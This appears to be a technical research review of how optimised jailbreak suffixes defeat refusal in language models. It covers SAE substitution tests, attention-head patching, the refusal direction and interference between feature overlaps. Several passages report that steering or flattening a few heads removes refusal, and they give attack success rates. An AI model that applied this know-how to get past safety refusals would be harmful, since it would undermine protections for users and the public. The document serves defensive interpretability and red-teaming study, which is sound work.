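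A small change to one of GPT-2's real activations usually makes little difference to the output. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) found that artificial activations built from SAE latents lacked this stability, even when the combinations of latents were made more realistic. An SAE reconstruction is also a sum of latents, so a model might respond to it less predictably than to the activation it replaces.

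Reconstruction error also reflects something about the activations and is not just noise. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*. A linear function of the original activation predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. Larger SAEs also did badly on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones.

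Engels and colleagues think the predictable part includes features that the dictionary has not yet learned. This is a serious problem for the test, because a suffix might work through one strong feature that is missing from the dictionary. The reconstruction would then omit that feature and refusal would return, just as it would if the reconstruction had lost 40 weak contributions.

To test whether the unpredictable part matters to the model, they next added each part of the error back to the reconstruction separately. They did this at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, where Saiyed and colleagues later ran their sparsity test. Adding either part improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to that part's size, so both parts matter. As the SAEs grew at a fixed sparsity, the unpredictable part stayed about the same size, which suggests that a larger dictionary alone would not remove it.

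An SAE may also easily pick up information that another SAE missed a few layers earlier. *What is the functional role of SAE errors* reports preliminary work on how Gemma 2 2B matches verbs to their subjects. Removing the SAE error from the part of the model's computation under study destroyed that part's performance, but restoring a small group of latents in later layers repaired it completely. Similarly, a suffix's effect could be hard for an SAE to represent at one layer but concentrated in a few latents at another.

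### Controls for damage

A better experiment would keep the substitution and compare it with changes of the same size that do not depend on whether a feature is weak or strong. A random control would move the activation by the length of the SAE's reconstruction error, in a direction drawn from the differences between real activations. The experimenter should match this length at each token, because the SAE probably makes larger errors on the gibberish suffix than on the request.

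The running example shows why this can work. Dropping the 40 features, which have a combined length of 3.16, changes the refusal readout by 1.0. Moving the activation the same distance in a random direction in a 4,096-dimensional stream would typically change the readout by only about 0.05. More realistic directions could change it more, so the experimenter should measure the change directly. If the suffix fails under both kinds of error even though the random error barely affects refusal, it is probably just fragile.

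A low-rank reconstruction tests a different kind of loss by keeping only the directions in which activations vary most. The experimenter chooses the number of directions so that the error is as large as the SAE's, and includes the refusal direction if it would otherwise be lost. The refusal readout is then unchanged, whether it results from one large overlap or 40 small ones. A suffix that works by lowering that readout should still work unless it also depends on the discarded directions.

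Lowering the threshold of a single SAE would be a cleaner test of sparsity than comparing separately trained SAEs, because the latents' directions would stay the same. In the running example, a threshold of 0.4 would restore the 40 weak activations. The table gives the results expected if the SAE recovers each feature's true activity.

| Change to the activation | 40 small overlaps | One large overlap | A suffix that any disturbance breaks |
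|---|---|---|---|
| SAE with a threshold of 0.6 | Fails | Works | Fails |
| Same SAE with a threshold of 0.4 | Works | Works | Fails unless the error becomes very small |
| Random error of equal size | Works | Works | Fails |
| Low-rank reconstruction with equal error | Works | Works | Fails |

A strong feature missing from the dictionary would also make the suffix fail with the SAE and survive the two matched controls. Lowering the threshold would help identify this case, because it cannot restore a feature for which the SAE has no latent. But several latents might each capture a little of the missing feature, so even a clear result at the lower threshold would need checking with other dictionaries.

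Adding the whole error back recreates the original activation, so the suffix has to work again, and this test only checks for mistakes in the code. Adding back just the part of the error that lies along the refusal direction would be more informative. If the jailbreak then works again, the SAE probably stopped it by restoring the refusal signal. If not, the SAE has damaged something else that the suffix depends on. The experimenter should make the same change to requests without a suffix, because lowering the refusal signal can cause a jailbreak by itself.

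Restricting the substitution to certain tokens would help show where reconstruction disrupts the jailbreak. If a suffix fails when the SAE reconstructs only the suffix tokens, the chat-template tokens may be receiving information from a poor reconstruction of the suffix. Substituting only at the chat-template tokens leaves the suffix intact and tests the state from which the model starts its answer. SAEs can be unreliable on those tokens, so the comparison with matched random error is especially important there. Substituting only on the words of the request would show how much the SAE disrupts the model's representation of the request.

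Each run should also include the request alone, some harmless requests and a set of jailbreaks in ordinary language. These readable jailbreaks resemble SAE training text and are less likely to depend on an exact string of tokens. If they fail as often as the suffixes do, the SAE is probably damaging the model generally. If they survive and the suffixes fail, the suffixes could still be failing either because they are fragile or because they rely on many weak contributions.

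Saiyed and colleagues tested this on 1,500 prompts from three existing jailbreak collections. When activations were replaced by reconstructions, the average success rate fell from 23.2% to 16.0% according to one classifier and from 44.8% to 41.4% according to another, with overlapping confidence intervals in both cases. For GCG suffixes made on the unmodified models, the overall rate fell from 59.4% to 17.5%. Substitution therefore seems to weaken optimised suffixes much more than other jailbreaks, but without matched error it is impossible to tell whether this is because the suffixes rely on weak features or because they break easily.

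The experimenter should then repeat the whole comparison with several SAEs, including some that differ only in their training seed. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* found that, when training compute is limited, reconstruction can appear to have converged while the dictionaries from different seeds still have little in common. Two SAEs with similar reconstruction errors might therefore keep different features. For every condition, the experimenter should record refusals and incoherent answers separately, because the prediction in the running example is that the model will start refusing again, not merely stop giving harmful answers.

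## Is the effect concentrated in a few attention heads?

A suffix can affect the chat-template tokens only through attention heads, so these heads must carry all of its effect on the start of the answer. If the suffix acts on a specific mechanism, a few heads should carry most of that effect. If it works by adding up many unrelated overlaps, the effect should be spread over many heads and layers, because there is no obvious reason for unrelated features to pass through the same heads.

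### From the suffix to the chat template

Ben-Tov and colleagues studied this route in the most detail. They ran GCG 300 times on Gemma 2 2B, each time against a single harmful request, and included suffixes from intermediate steps, for a total of about 1,200. They then paired each suffix with each of 741 harmful requests, which gave nearly 900,000 prompts. They call the share of requests a suffix works on its universality. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%.

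They then took 1,000 successful jailbreaks and, in every layer, blocked one later group of tokens at a time from attending to the suffix. Blocking the chat-template tokens made nearly all the jailbreaks fail, while blocking any other group only occasionally made one fail.

Part of this result follows from the architecture, because the content of the suffix cannot affect the first word of the answer when this path is blocked. A second, more informative version of the experiment forced the answer to begin with a phrase of assent. Blocking the same path still stopped more than 60% of the jailbreaks for most suffixes, so the suffix must do more through the template tokens than make the model say "Sure".

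Patching gave similar results. Ben-Tov and colleagues made 300 pairs of prompts, each pairing the same request with one suffix that worked and one that failed. They copied the attention outputs at the template tokens from the successful prompt into the failed one, which turned most of the failures into successes. Patching the first few tokens of the answer as well raised the success rate slightly. The copied outputs also contain information from the request, so the patch does not isolate the suffix's contribution.

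Both experiments changed every head in every layer at once. They locate the effect at a few token positions, but a suffix that acted equally through all 208 heads of Gemma 2 2B could have produced the same results.

### The suffix's share of attention

Ben-Tov and colleagues also measured how much of the attention output comes from the suffix. Let Y be the total attention output at the last template token in one layer, and let Y_T be the part that comes from a group of tokens T, added up over all heads. The dominance score of T is

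D_T = (Y_T·Y) / (Y·Y)

Suppose the suffix contributes (3, 1) and the request contributes (1, −1), so Y is (4, 0). The suffix then has a dominance of 12/16, or 0.75, and the request has 0.25. The scores of all the tokens add up to 1, but a single group can score below 0 or above 1.

In the upper half of the layers, GCG suffixes scored more than 1.5 times as high as other kinds of suffix, including handwritten jailbreaks, and the request's score fell. Suffixes with higher dominance tended to work on more requests. Among 350 suffixes, the rank correlation between dominance at layer 20 and universality was 0.55, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.47 to 0.62. The correlation was similar on a separate set of requests, and it reached 0.62 at the best layer of Qwen2.5 1.5B.

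The trend held when the researchers used only prompts that the model refused, so high dominance is not just a by-product of success. A correlation of 0.55 leaves about 70% of the variation in rank unexplained. Some of the suffixes came from different steps of the same search, so the interval is probably too narrow. Dominance adds up the contributions of all heads, so it cannot show how many of them matter.

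### Suppressing the top 1%

Ben-Tov and colleagues tested a defence that is more relevant to this question. They divided attention into contributions, one for each combination of source token, template token, layer and head. Among the contributions from the user's message to the template tokens, they selected the 1% with the highest attention weights and shrank those contributions to a tenth of their size.

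| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after | Change in MMLU accuracy | Change in AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 60.0% | 9.3% | −1.0 points | −2.2 points |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 60.0% | 16.3% | −0.7 points | −1.0 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.0% | 23.7% | −0.6 points | −1.6 points |

AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to those of a reference model. The success rates all start at 60% because the researchers built each test set from 60% successful prompts, 20% failures and 20% borderline cases.

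The small loss of general ability suggests that the defence removes something fairly specific to the attack. But the top 1% of contributions could involve far more than 1% of the heads. A 15-token request with a 20-token suffix has 35 source tokens. With five template tokens and 208 heads, Gemma 2 2B would have 36,400 contributions, and the top 1% would be 364, enough to include every head at least once.

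The 364 selected contributions are also the largest. Each head's weights at one position add up to 1, so 208 heads at five positions have a total weight of 1,040, and the selected contributions could hold up to 35% of it. Counting the heads they come from would show whether the effect is concentrated. Removing the same total weight from randomly chosen contributions would test whether the selection matters.

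### The heads that write to the refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues looked at individual heads in their study of one suffix in Qwen 1.8B Chat. They measured how far each head's output at the last token points along the refusal direction. They then selected the eight heads that contributed most on harmful requests and compared them across 128 requests with no suffix, a random suffix and the adversarial suffix.

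The adversarial suffix greatly reduced the contributions of these heads compared with the other two conditions. The heads normally attend mostly to the request, but with the adversarial suffix they attended to the suffix instead. This supports the targeted account, since the eight heads are only about 2% of the model's 384.

However, Arditi and colleagues chose these heads because they contribute most to refusal, so their contributions could fall the most. If the suffix had weakened every head by the same proportion, the top eight would have shown the same large fall. The analysis does not measure what share of the total fall came from these heads, and the researchers did not restore the heads' outputs to see whether refusal returned.

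Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) later compared several attacks in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*. They scored each attention head in Llama 2 7B by the size of its output along the refusal direction. The combined score of the top eight heads fell under every type of jailbreak they tested, including a variant of GCG. Different attacks weakened different heads, and one type raised one head's score while lowering the total. Jailbreaks may therefore not all work through the same group of heads.

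### Does refusal depend on a few heads?

Several studies have disabled heads without using a jailbreak. In *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) found, for each harmful request, the head whose removal most changed the model's output. They then flattened that head's attention so that it gave equal weight to every available token. This raised the attack success rate in Llama 2 7B from 4% to 64%. Flattening most of the model's 1,024 heads had little effect.

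When Zhou and colleagues disabled one head selected for a whole set of requests, the result depended on the method. Flattening the head's attention raised the success rate by about 60 percentage points, but shrinking its output almost to zero changed the rate by at most one point. They suggest that other parts of the model can make up for a missing output. A head with flattened attention still writes to the residual stream, but its output is misleading. A suffix that redirects a head's attention may have the same effect, so deleting heads can be a poor imitation of an attack.

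Other deletion experiments give conflicting evidence on how concentrated refusal is. Huang and colleagues give an example in which Llama 3 8B answered a harmful request after they removed 50 of its 1,024 heads. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) reports that removing selected heads weakened refusal more than removing random ones. But in *Attention Is Where You Attack* (2026), Srivastava and Panda found that zeroing up to 20 heads reversed at most one refusal in each of three models. They infer that the rest of the model compensates, but they had selected heads that attend strongly to the system prompt, which may not be the heads that recognise a harmful request.

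*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) also did not find a small group of heads whose removal made Qwen2.5 1.5B comply. Removing attention more broadly reduced the measured refusal rate to zero, but the model produced gibberish. Someone who counts refusals without reading the answers could mistake this for a jailbreak.

### Heads that jailbreaks suppress

In *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, Yin, Han and Li (2026) compared requests that the model refused with jailbroken versions of the same requests that it answered. The attacks included GCG. Only 176 pairs for Llama 3 8B and 378 for Llama 2 7B qualified, out of about 10,000 attempts.

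In each model, about 20 heads responded to harmful requests, but much more weakly under attack. More than 60% of these heads were in the first four layers. A similar number of heads, mostly in the middle layers, became more active under attack, which may explain why parts of the model still represent the request as harmful.

Yin and colleagues tested whether the weakened heads matter by pushing their outputs away from refusal while leaving the requests unmodified. Changing eight heads raised the attack success rate from about zero to 95.0% in Llama 3 and 81.6% in Llama 2. Changing about 20 random heads produced rates of 4.0% and 10.2%, respectively.

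This shows that changing a few heads is enough to stop refusal, but not that the attacks depend on those heads. Yin and colleagues do not claim that real attacks use only this route. The size of the push also varies with how strongly a head connects to the refusal direction, so a fairer control would use random heads that receive equally large pushes. The most useful addition would be the reverse experiment, restoring the eight heads to their normal outputs during a successful GCG attack and checking whether the model refuses.

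Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, came closer to testing this by patching heads one at a time. Their jailbreak relies on where an ordinary phrase appears in the prompt. Most heads in Llama 2 7B had little effect, but a few in layers 15–17 and 25–27 had much more. The jailbreak's success rate on one set of requests was 58%. Amplifying three heads that support refusal cut it to 16%, while amplifying three that favour continuing the text instead raised it to 92%. At least one readable jailbreak therefore depends heavily on a few heads, but an optimised suffix might not.

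### Patching heads in order

None of these studies patches individual heads between successful and failed suffixes. Such an experiment could pair successful and failed suffixes from the same search, as in the proposed test of active latents. The two suffixes in each pair would have the same length and follow the same request.

The experimenter first needs a measure of refusal. Let L be the model's score for its most likely refusal token minus its score for its most likely compliance token, at the start of the answer. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) normalises this difference to measure the effect of a patch, and the same idea gives

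recovered refusal = (L_patched − L_success) / (L_failure − L_success)

The experimenter would copy each head's output at the template tokens from the failed prompt into the successful one and record the recovered refusal, c. A c of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, and 1 means that refusal is as strong as with the failed suffix. They would then patch several heads at once, adding them in order from largest c to smallest, and plot recovered refusal against the number of heads patched. As with the latents, they should rank the heads on one set of requests and measure the curve on another.

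The participation ratio summarises the individual contributions in one number:

effective number of heads = (sum of c)² / (sum of c²)

The participation ratio measures how many heads share the effect. It is the square of the summed contributions divided by the sum of their squares, so it equals 1 if one head produces the whole effect and n if n heads contribute equally. For example, contributions of 4, 3, 1, 1 and 1 sum to 10 and their squares sum to 28, which gives a ratio of 100/28, or about 3.6. If the effects of patches add up, patching the top two of these heads recovers 70% of the total effect, while patching two of 50 equal heads recovers only 4%.

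The ratio can mislead when some contributions are negative. This is realistic because *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) identifies heads in reasoning models that push against refusal. Adding a contribution of −4 to the five above reduces the ratio to 0.8, which is less than one head. The experimenter should therefore calculate the ratio separately for positive and negative contributions.

Many tiny contributions cause the opposite problem. Adding 1,000 heads that contribute 0.01 each would raise the ratio from 3.6 to 14, and measurement noise could have a similar effect. Patching between two failed suffixes would show how much noise to expect. The ratio should also be calculated for each suffix before averaging, because if each suffix relies on a different small set of heads, averaging the contributions first would make the effect look diffuse.

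Patching also requires controls for general disruption. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) uses two that would work here: patching the same number of randomly chosen heads, and patching the chosen heads with outputs from a prompt that lacks the relevant content. For jailbreaks, that prompt could be a harmless request with a failed suffix. If refusal returns even then, the patch is probably just breaking a fragile jailbreak. The paper patches the outputs of heads instead of their keys and values, because several heads can share keys and values in newer models.

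### Comparisons and compensation

The number of heads means little without a baseline for ordinary refusal. If only ten heads normally write the refusal signal, any suffix that weakens it will appear to act through those ten heads, even if hundreds of small influences reach them from earlier layers. The experimenter should also patch heads between harmful and harmless requests that have no suffix, and calculate the same ratio.

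If the suffix acts through far fewer heads than ordinary refusal uses, it probably exploits a weak point. If it acts through many more, it must be weakening refusal through heads that normally play little part in it, which fits the interference account better. Harmless suffixes, such as a request for a short answer, would show how many heads any added text tends to affect.

Heads also depend on one another. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) studied heads that detect harmful content and later heads that write the refusal signal. It swapped the detection heads' outputs between harmful and neutral prompts, and in five of six models, swaps in both directions changed the refusal heads' contribution. Inserting the harmful prompt's outputs into the neutral prompt closed 39% to 71% of the gap between the two prompts, while inserting the neutral prompt's outputs into the harmful prompt closed only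 20% to 35%. The refusal heads apparently receive similar information from elsewhere, which would help them compensate when one source is missing.

Because heads can depend on one another, patching them one at a time can give the wrong count of heads involved. It misses pairs that restore refusal only together, which the experimenter could find by starting with every head patched and returning them to their jailbroken outputs one at a time. If either of two heads can restore refusal alone, single-head patching credits each with the full effect, so the contributions add up to more than the total. Repeating the experiment with the later heads held fixed would separate a head's direct effect from its effect through other heads.

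### Interference inside a head

Even if one head produced the whole effect, interference could still be the cause. A head computes an attention score for each earlier token by taking the scaled dot product of the current token's query vector and the earlier token's key vector. A function called softmax then turns the scores into attention weights that add up to 1. Many small accidental overlaps can add up in the score, just as they can in the refusal readout.

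Suppose a head at the last template token splits its attention between a request token with a score of 2 and a suffix token with a score of 0. Their attention weights are 0.88 and 0.12. Now suppose the suffix token activates 40 unrelated features, each of which overlaps slightly with the head's query and adds 0.1 to the token's score. The score rises to 4 and the weights reverse. If the head adds 1.0 to the refusal readout when it attends fully to the request and nothing when it attends to the suffix, its contribution falls from 0.88 to 0.12.

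Patching would attribute all of this effect to one head, and the participation ratio would be 1. The result would be the same if a single feature had added 4 to the score because the model had learned to look for it.

Attention heads may be especially prone to interference because they work in fewer dimensions than the residual stream. Two random directions typically overlap by about 0.09 in a head with 128 dimensions, compared with 0.016 in a stream with 4,096. But a head may respond to only some of the stream's features, which would reduce the interference.

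An effect spread across many heads would not rule out a targeted mechanism either, since a model can learn to use many heads for refusal. Huang and colleagues encouraged this by randomly disabling heads during training. Refusal then depended on more heads, and the models resisted several jailbreaks better. A targeted attack on such a model would have to affect many heads, even if each had learned to detect harmful requests.

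### The features behind an attention score

To distinguish these cases, the experimenter could find out why the important heads attend to the suffix. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) gives a formula that divides an attention score into contributions from pairs of SAE latents. Let z_i be the value of latent i at the template token and z'_j the value of latent j at a suffix token. The head turns the direction of latent i into a query vector q_i and that of latent j into a key vector k_j. If d is the number of dimensions in the head, the score is approximately

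s = (1/√d) × (sum over i and j of z_i z'_j (q_i·k_j)) + terms from the offsets

The experimenter would compare these contributions for a successful and a failed suffix, then calculate the participation ratio over pairs of latents instead of heads. A high ratio would mean that the head's attention comes from many small matches. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) shows the opposite case in a toy model, where one pair of features accounts for nearly all of how much more a head attends to one token than another.

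The formula leaves out reconstruction error, which may be large on gibberish. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) uses a different method to find features and reports how much of each score those features leave unexplained. A study of suffixes should also report the unexplained part.

The next step is to remove the leading latents and see whether the head attends to the request again. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) describes a suitable method, which removes a feature from the input to only the queries or only the keys and measures how much the attention pattern changes. If the head attends to the request again but the model still complies, the suffix must also act in another way.

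Finally, the experimenter should look for the same pairs of latents in ordinary text. If a pair regularly makes the head attend to relevant words there, the model has probably learned to use it. If the two latents almost never occur together outside adversarial suffixes, training had little opportunity to create or correct the match, so accidental overlap is the more likely explanation.

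## Does the shift in activations follow the overlaps between feature directions?

Overlaps between feature directions bear more directly on why parts of a model affect refusal than counts of latents or heads, which show only how many parts a suffix acts through. Suppose unrelated features weaken refusal only because their directions overlap with the refusal direction. An experimenter should then be able to calculate how far the refusal signal will fall from the size of each overlap and how strongly the suffix activates each feature. If the suffix instead weakens features that represent harm or refusal, the unrelated features should contribute little to that fall.

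### Attack profiles in image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues tested a similar prediction in vision transformers. These models have many nonlinear layers between the pixels and the class scores, so Proposition 1 does not give the best attack. The researchers instead compared two lists of numbers, each with one entry per class.

The latent profile comes from the network's weights alone. For an attack from class s to class t, its entry for class c is the overlap between that class's vector and the attack direction:

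latent profile: w_c·(w_t − w_s)

The input profile describes the attack on one image. If δ is the change to the pixels and g_c is the gradient of class c's score with respect to the pixels, the entry for class c estimates how far the change pushes the image towards that class:

input profile: g_c·δ

If attacks exploit overlaps, the scores of bystander classes should rise and fall in the pattern of the latent profile. In one attack that made the model classify a truck as a car, the change to the image also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse". Stevinson and colleagues calculated the correlation between the two profiles for each successful attack. They left out the source and target classes because any successful attack has to raise the target's score relative to the source's, so those two entries would agree whatever the mechanism and inflate the correlation.

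The table gives the average correlations for bottlenecks of different widths, expressed as dimensions per class.

| Dataset | Classes | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.33 |

The correlation falls as the bottleneck widens, as the interference account predicts. Two other kinds of network showed the same trend on CIFAR-10. Removing the bottleneck and increasing weight decay reduced the effective number of dimensions from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

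However, part of the correlation comes from the setup itself. A class's score is w_c·h, so the input profile is roughly w_c·Δh, where Δh is the shift in the bottleneck. Both profiles therefore compare a direction with the same class vectors, and two directions can differ in only a few ways in two dimensions. A random shift with a positive component along w_t − w_s would have an average cosine of 0.64 with that direction in two dimensions, but only 0.26 in ten. Random changes that happen to fool the classifier would make a suitable baseline, but Stevinson and colleagues do not report one for these correlations.

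The low correlation at the widest CIFAR-10 bottleneck is also hard to interpret. The average overlap between classes is 0.12, close to the 0.11 that ten directions would have if they were spaced as evenly as possible. With perfectly even spacing, the latent profile would be zero for every bystander class, so the input profile would have nothing to correlate with. Yet attacks succeeded almost as often at this width as at the narrowest one, so an attack can work without following the overlaps.

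In these classifiers, classes that look alike, such as cats and dogs, tended to have directions that were closer together, and a car has more in common with a ship than with a horse. Stevinson and colleagues also tried a network pretrained on millions of images, which made almost no mistakes on CIFAR-10. Its classes were about evenly spaced, in an order that varied between training runs. The uneven overlaps in the other networks therefore probably reflect which classes they confuse, and an attack that follows them may be exploiting a learned resemblance. A test on refusal would have to separate related features from unrelated ones, which this experiment did not need to do.

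### Shared overlaps and transfer

If overlaps determine which attacks work, an attack made for one network should work on another that has similar overlaps. Stevinson and colleagues tested this in their toy classifier, with seven classes in two dimensions. They controlled how similar the networks became by changing which inputs tended to occur together in the training data.

When the inputs were independent, networks trained from different random seeds arranged their classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When inputs from pairs of classes occurred together, the arrangements were more alike and 33% transferred. In a third version, the classes formed a ring and each tended to occur with its neighbours. The networks then learned nearly the same arrangement, apart from rotation, which leaves every overlap unchanged, and 98% of attacks transferred.

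The three groups of networks also had different training data, which could affect transfer in other ways. Comparing networks within one group would avoid this problem. Transfer rates in the paired condition had a standard deviation of 18 percentage points, which should be enough to check whether the networks with the most similar overlaps also had the most transfer.

The transfer of suffixes between language models would not by itself distinguish the accounts, because two models that learned similar refusal features would share a weakness under the targeted account too. Saiyed and colleagues found that suffixes made for different models activate some of the same latents, but they did not measure how those latents overlap with the refusal direction.

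### Interference patterns shared by language models

Gong and colleagues (ICLR 2026) looked for overlaps shared between language models. For the text-based experiment described earlier, they chose words using the overlaps in their two small models and also tried those words on three larger ones. The table shows the gain in success rate over random words, in percentage points, for the features with the largest overlaps.

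| Target words | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | +2.5 | +2.1 | +3.7 |
| Numbers | +1.3 | +2.8 | +1.8 |
| Science | +2.1 | +0.3 | +6.0 |
| People | +2.3 | +0.3 | +2.3 |
| Animals | +1.9 | +2.6 | +1.4 |
| Emotions | −1.4 | +0.4 | +4.5 |
| Colours | +1.0 | −2.1 | +0.6 |
| Times | −0.4 | +1.5 | −0.8 |

The gain is positive in 20 of the 24 cases, but it averages only 1.5 points. Refusal was not one of the targets.

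It is doubtful that overlap caused these gains. The effect should be clearest in the two small models, because Gong and colleagues measured the overlaps there, but words from overlapping features beat random words in only 9 of 16 cases in those models. The measure also gave an odd result in Gemma, where words from features that overlap with the animal features raised animal words more often (41.0%) than words from the animal features themselves (26.1%).

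Steering the larger models internally had much stronger effects. For some types of target, including locations and emotions, Gong and colleagues could bring relevant words into the top ten predictions more than 95% of the time. But they used gradients to do this, and the size of the overlap had made little difference to gradient steering in the small models. They also tuned the steering strength and reported no random baseline for the larger models.

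The best evidence that overlap matters comes from steering along feature directions, but it does not carry over directly to jailbreaks. Gong and colleagues tried both positive and negative steering strengths and kept whichever raised the target most. Their results therefore do not show whether the sign of an overlap predicts the direction of the effect, and the effect of a jailbreak suffix depends on that sign. Most overlaps are also small. In one layer of Pythia-70M, 85.5% were below 0.1, a range that Gong and colleagues used as the baseline in one experiment. According to the interference account, overlaps this small can add up to a jailbreak.

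They conclude that the patterns are stable across models and not random, and Gong and colleagues say the same in the slide summarising the work. If they are right, this would help explain how a suffix could transfer through interference. The overlaps would also seem less accidental, because two models are unlikely to pack the same unrelated features together by chance. The models may instead have learned the same obscure association from similar text.

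### Dividing up the fall in refusal

No published study appears to have divided a suffix's effect on refusal among features, although the calculation is simple. It uses the same contributions as the resetting experiment, but adds them up over all latents and includes the reconstruction error e. If Δ marks the change from a failed suffix to a successful one at the same chat-template token, r is the refusal direction scaled to length 1 and d_i is the direction of latent i, the change in the refusal readout is

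Δ(r·h) = sum over i of Δz_i(d_i·r) + r·Δe

The experimenter then splits the sum into three parts: the latents related to refusal by meaning, the other latents, and the error. The direction r should come from requests without suffixes, so that the suffixes under study do not influence it.

In the running example, the readout is 1.0 with the failed suffix and 0 with the successful one. Assume for simplicity that r is exactly the direction of the refusal feature and that the failed suffix activates none of the 40 unrelated features. The drop of 1.0 can then be made up in several ways.

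| What happens | Related latents | Unrelated latents | Error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The suffix turns off the refusal feature | −1.0 | 0 | 0 | −1.0 |
| 40 small overlaps, and the SAE is accurate | 0 | −1.0 | 0 | −1.0 |
| 40 small overlaps, but the SAE drops weak features | 0 | 0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| 40 small overlaps, but the SAE misses the refusal feature | −1.0 | −1.0 | +1.0 | −1.0 |

The last row shows how the test could go wrong. As in the substitution test, interference can make a simple encoder turn off the refusal latent while the feature itself is still active. The refusal latent then seems to account for the entire fall, the unrelated latents account for the same fall again, and the error term cancels the double counting. Someone who looked only at the refusal latents would conclude that the suffix had targeted them. Yeo and colleagues report that jailbreaks suppress specific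 refusal latents, which would happen in both the first row and the last. A large error term, whether positive or negative, means that this division of the fall is unreliable.

An intervention could check the division between related and unrelated latents. *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (2025) tests the role of selected latents in refusal by setting them to zero. In this experiment, the experimenter would instead reset the unrelated latents to the values they had with the failed suffix, then separately do the same for the related ones. In the case in the second row of the table, only resetting the unrelated latents would restore refusal.

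### Avoiding a circular test

A successful suffix will usually lower r·h whether it works through interference or a targeted mechanism, so the fall itself is not evidence for interference. The terms add up to the fall for every SAE, so their sum is not evidence either. The evidence has to come from how the fall divides among the terms and from comparisons that could have come out differently.

The experimenter can compare the real sum with shuffled sums, which keep every Δz_i but randomly swap directions among unrelated latents that are active about equally often. In the running example, the shuffled sums would typically be about 0.16 above or below zero, while the real sum is −1.0. If the real sum looks like the shuffled ones, the suffix is not exploiting the overlaps of unrelated latents.

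A statistically significant difference from the shuffled sums would not by itself show that interference is the main cause of a jailbreak. The size of the contribution from unrelated latents matters more. The search that produces a suffix keeps any change that helps, so a suffix that mainly targets refusal features may also pick up some useful overlaps. If unrelated latents contributed −0.2 to a total of −1.0, a large sample could show that the contribution was real, but it would still be a minor part of the jailbreak.

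The experimenter should also compare failed suffixes with one another in the same way, to see how much the unrelated sum varies when the outcome stays the same. If the sum often reaches −1.0 between two failed suffixes, a sum of that size is not enough to cause a jailbreak.

### Predicting which suffixes work

A stronger test would use the overlaps to predict whether suffixes left out of the analysis succeed. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, have already tested whether the total fall in refusal predicts success. For each of four chat models, they used GCG to make 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests, then tried each suffix on the other 99 requests. This gave 990,000 combinations of suffix and request per model, many of which failed.

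Researchers measured how far each suffix pushed the activation away from the refusal direction and how far it moved the activation in all other directions. Suffixes that pushed the activation further from the refusal direction transferred to more requests. Movement in other directions mattered less, and its role varied by model. Similarity between the original request and the new one predicted transfer only weakly.

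Their push is Δ(r·h) with the sign reversed, except that they compare each suffix with the request alone. They did not divide the push among features, so their result fits both accounts. With an SAE for each model, the same kind of data could be used to test whether the unrelated part of the push predicts success on new requests after accounting for the related part, as it should if the interference account is correct.

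As with the count of active latents, some of the differences could be consequences of the model's decision to comply. To avoid this problem, the experimenter could append each suffix to harmless requests, which the model would answer anyway, and measure the latents it activates. They would then add up the unrelated overlaps from these measurements and use the total to predict which suffixes jailbreak harmful requests. In the running example, the successful suffix would score −1.0 and most failed ones would score close to zero. A failed prediction would be less informative than a successful one, since a suffix may activate different latents after a different request.

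A similar prediction can be made about whether a suffix transfers between models. The experimenter would match latents in the two models by the text that activates them, then add up their overlaps with the second model's refusal direction. Suppose a suffix activates the same 40 features in both models, with overlaps of the same size, but some of the overlaps change sign. If the second model refuses whenever its readout is above 0.3, the suffix works only if at least 34 of the 40 overlaps remain negative, which would almost never happen if the signs were random.

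Under the targeted account, transfer should instead depend on whether the suffix weakens the related latents in the second model. The most useful test cases are pairs of models for which the two predictions differ, such as models with similar refusal features but different overlaps between those features and the others.

### Deciding which latents are unrelated

This analysis depends on deciding which latents are unrelated to refusal, and the boundary is not obvious. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) breaks down a refusal direction in one small model into seven main latents. They respond to features including hedging, official-sounding language, polite phrasing and apologies, and only one of them writes the opening token that carries the causal effect. A latent for polite phrasing could count as part of refusal or as unrelated style. Putting such latents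 in an intermediate category for refusal style would keep this choice from determining the result.

Selecting refusal latents by their overlap with r would make the test circular. Yeo and colleagues first take the ten latents in each layer whose directions are most similar to r, then keep those with the largest estimated effects on the output. This suits their goal of finding latents that control refusal, but in an overlap test it would put the latents with the largest overlaps in the related group regardless of what they represent.

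Other methods do not use the overlaps. Joad and colleagues, for example, found refusal latents by comparing firing rates. Another method is to change a latent on ordinary harmful requests and see whether the refusal latents respond. When Yeo and colleagues weakened latents for harmful content, the refusal latents were suppressed at a rate of 0.48 in Gemma 2 2B and 0.51 in Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 0.05 and 0.19 for random latents. Such evidence can reveal a learned connection that a description misses, but an accidental overlap could produce the same response.

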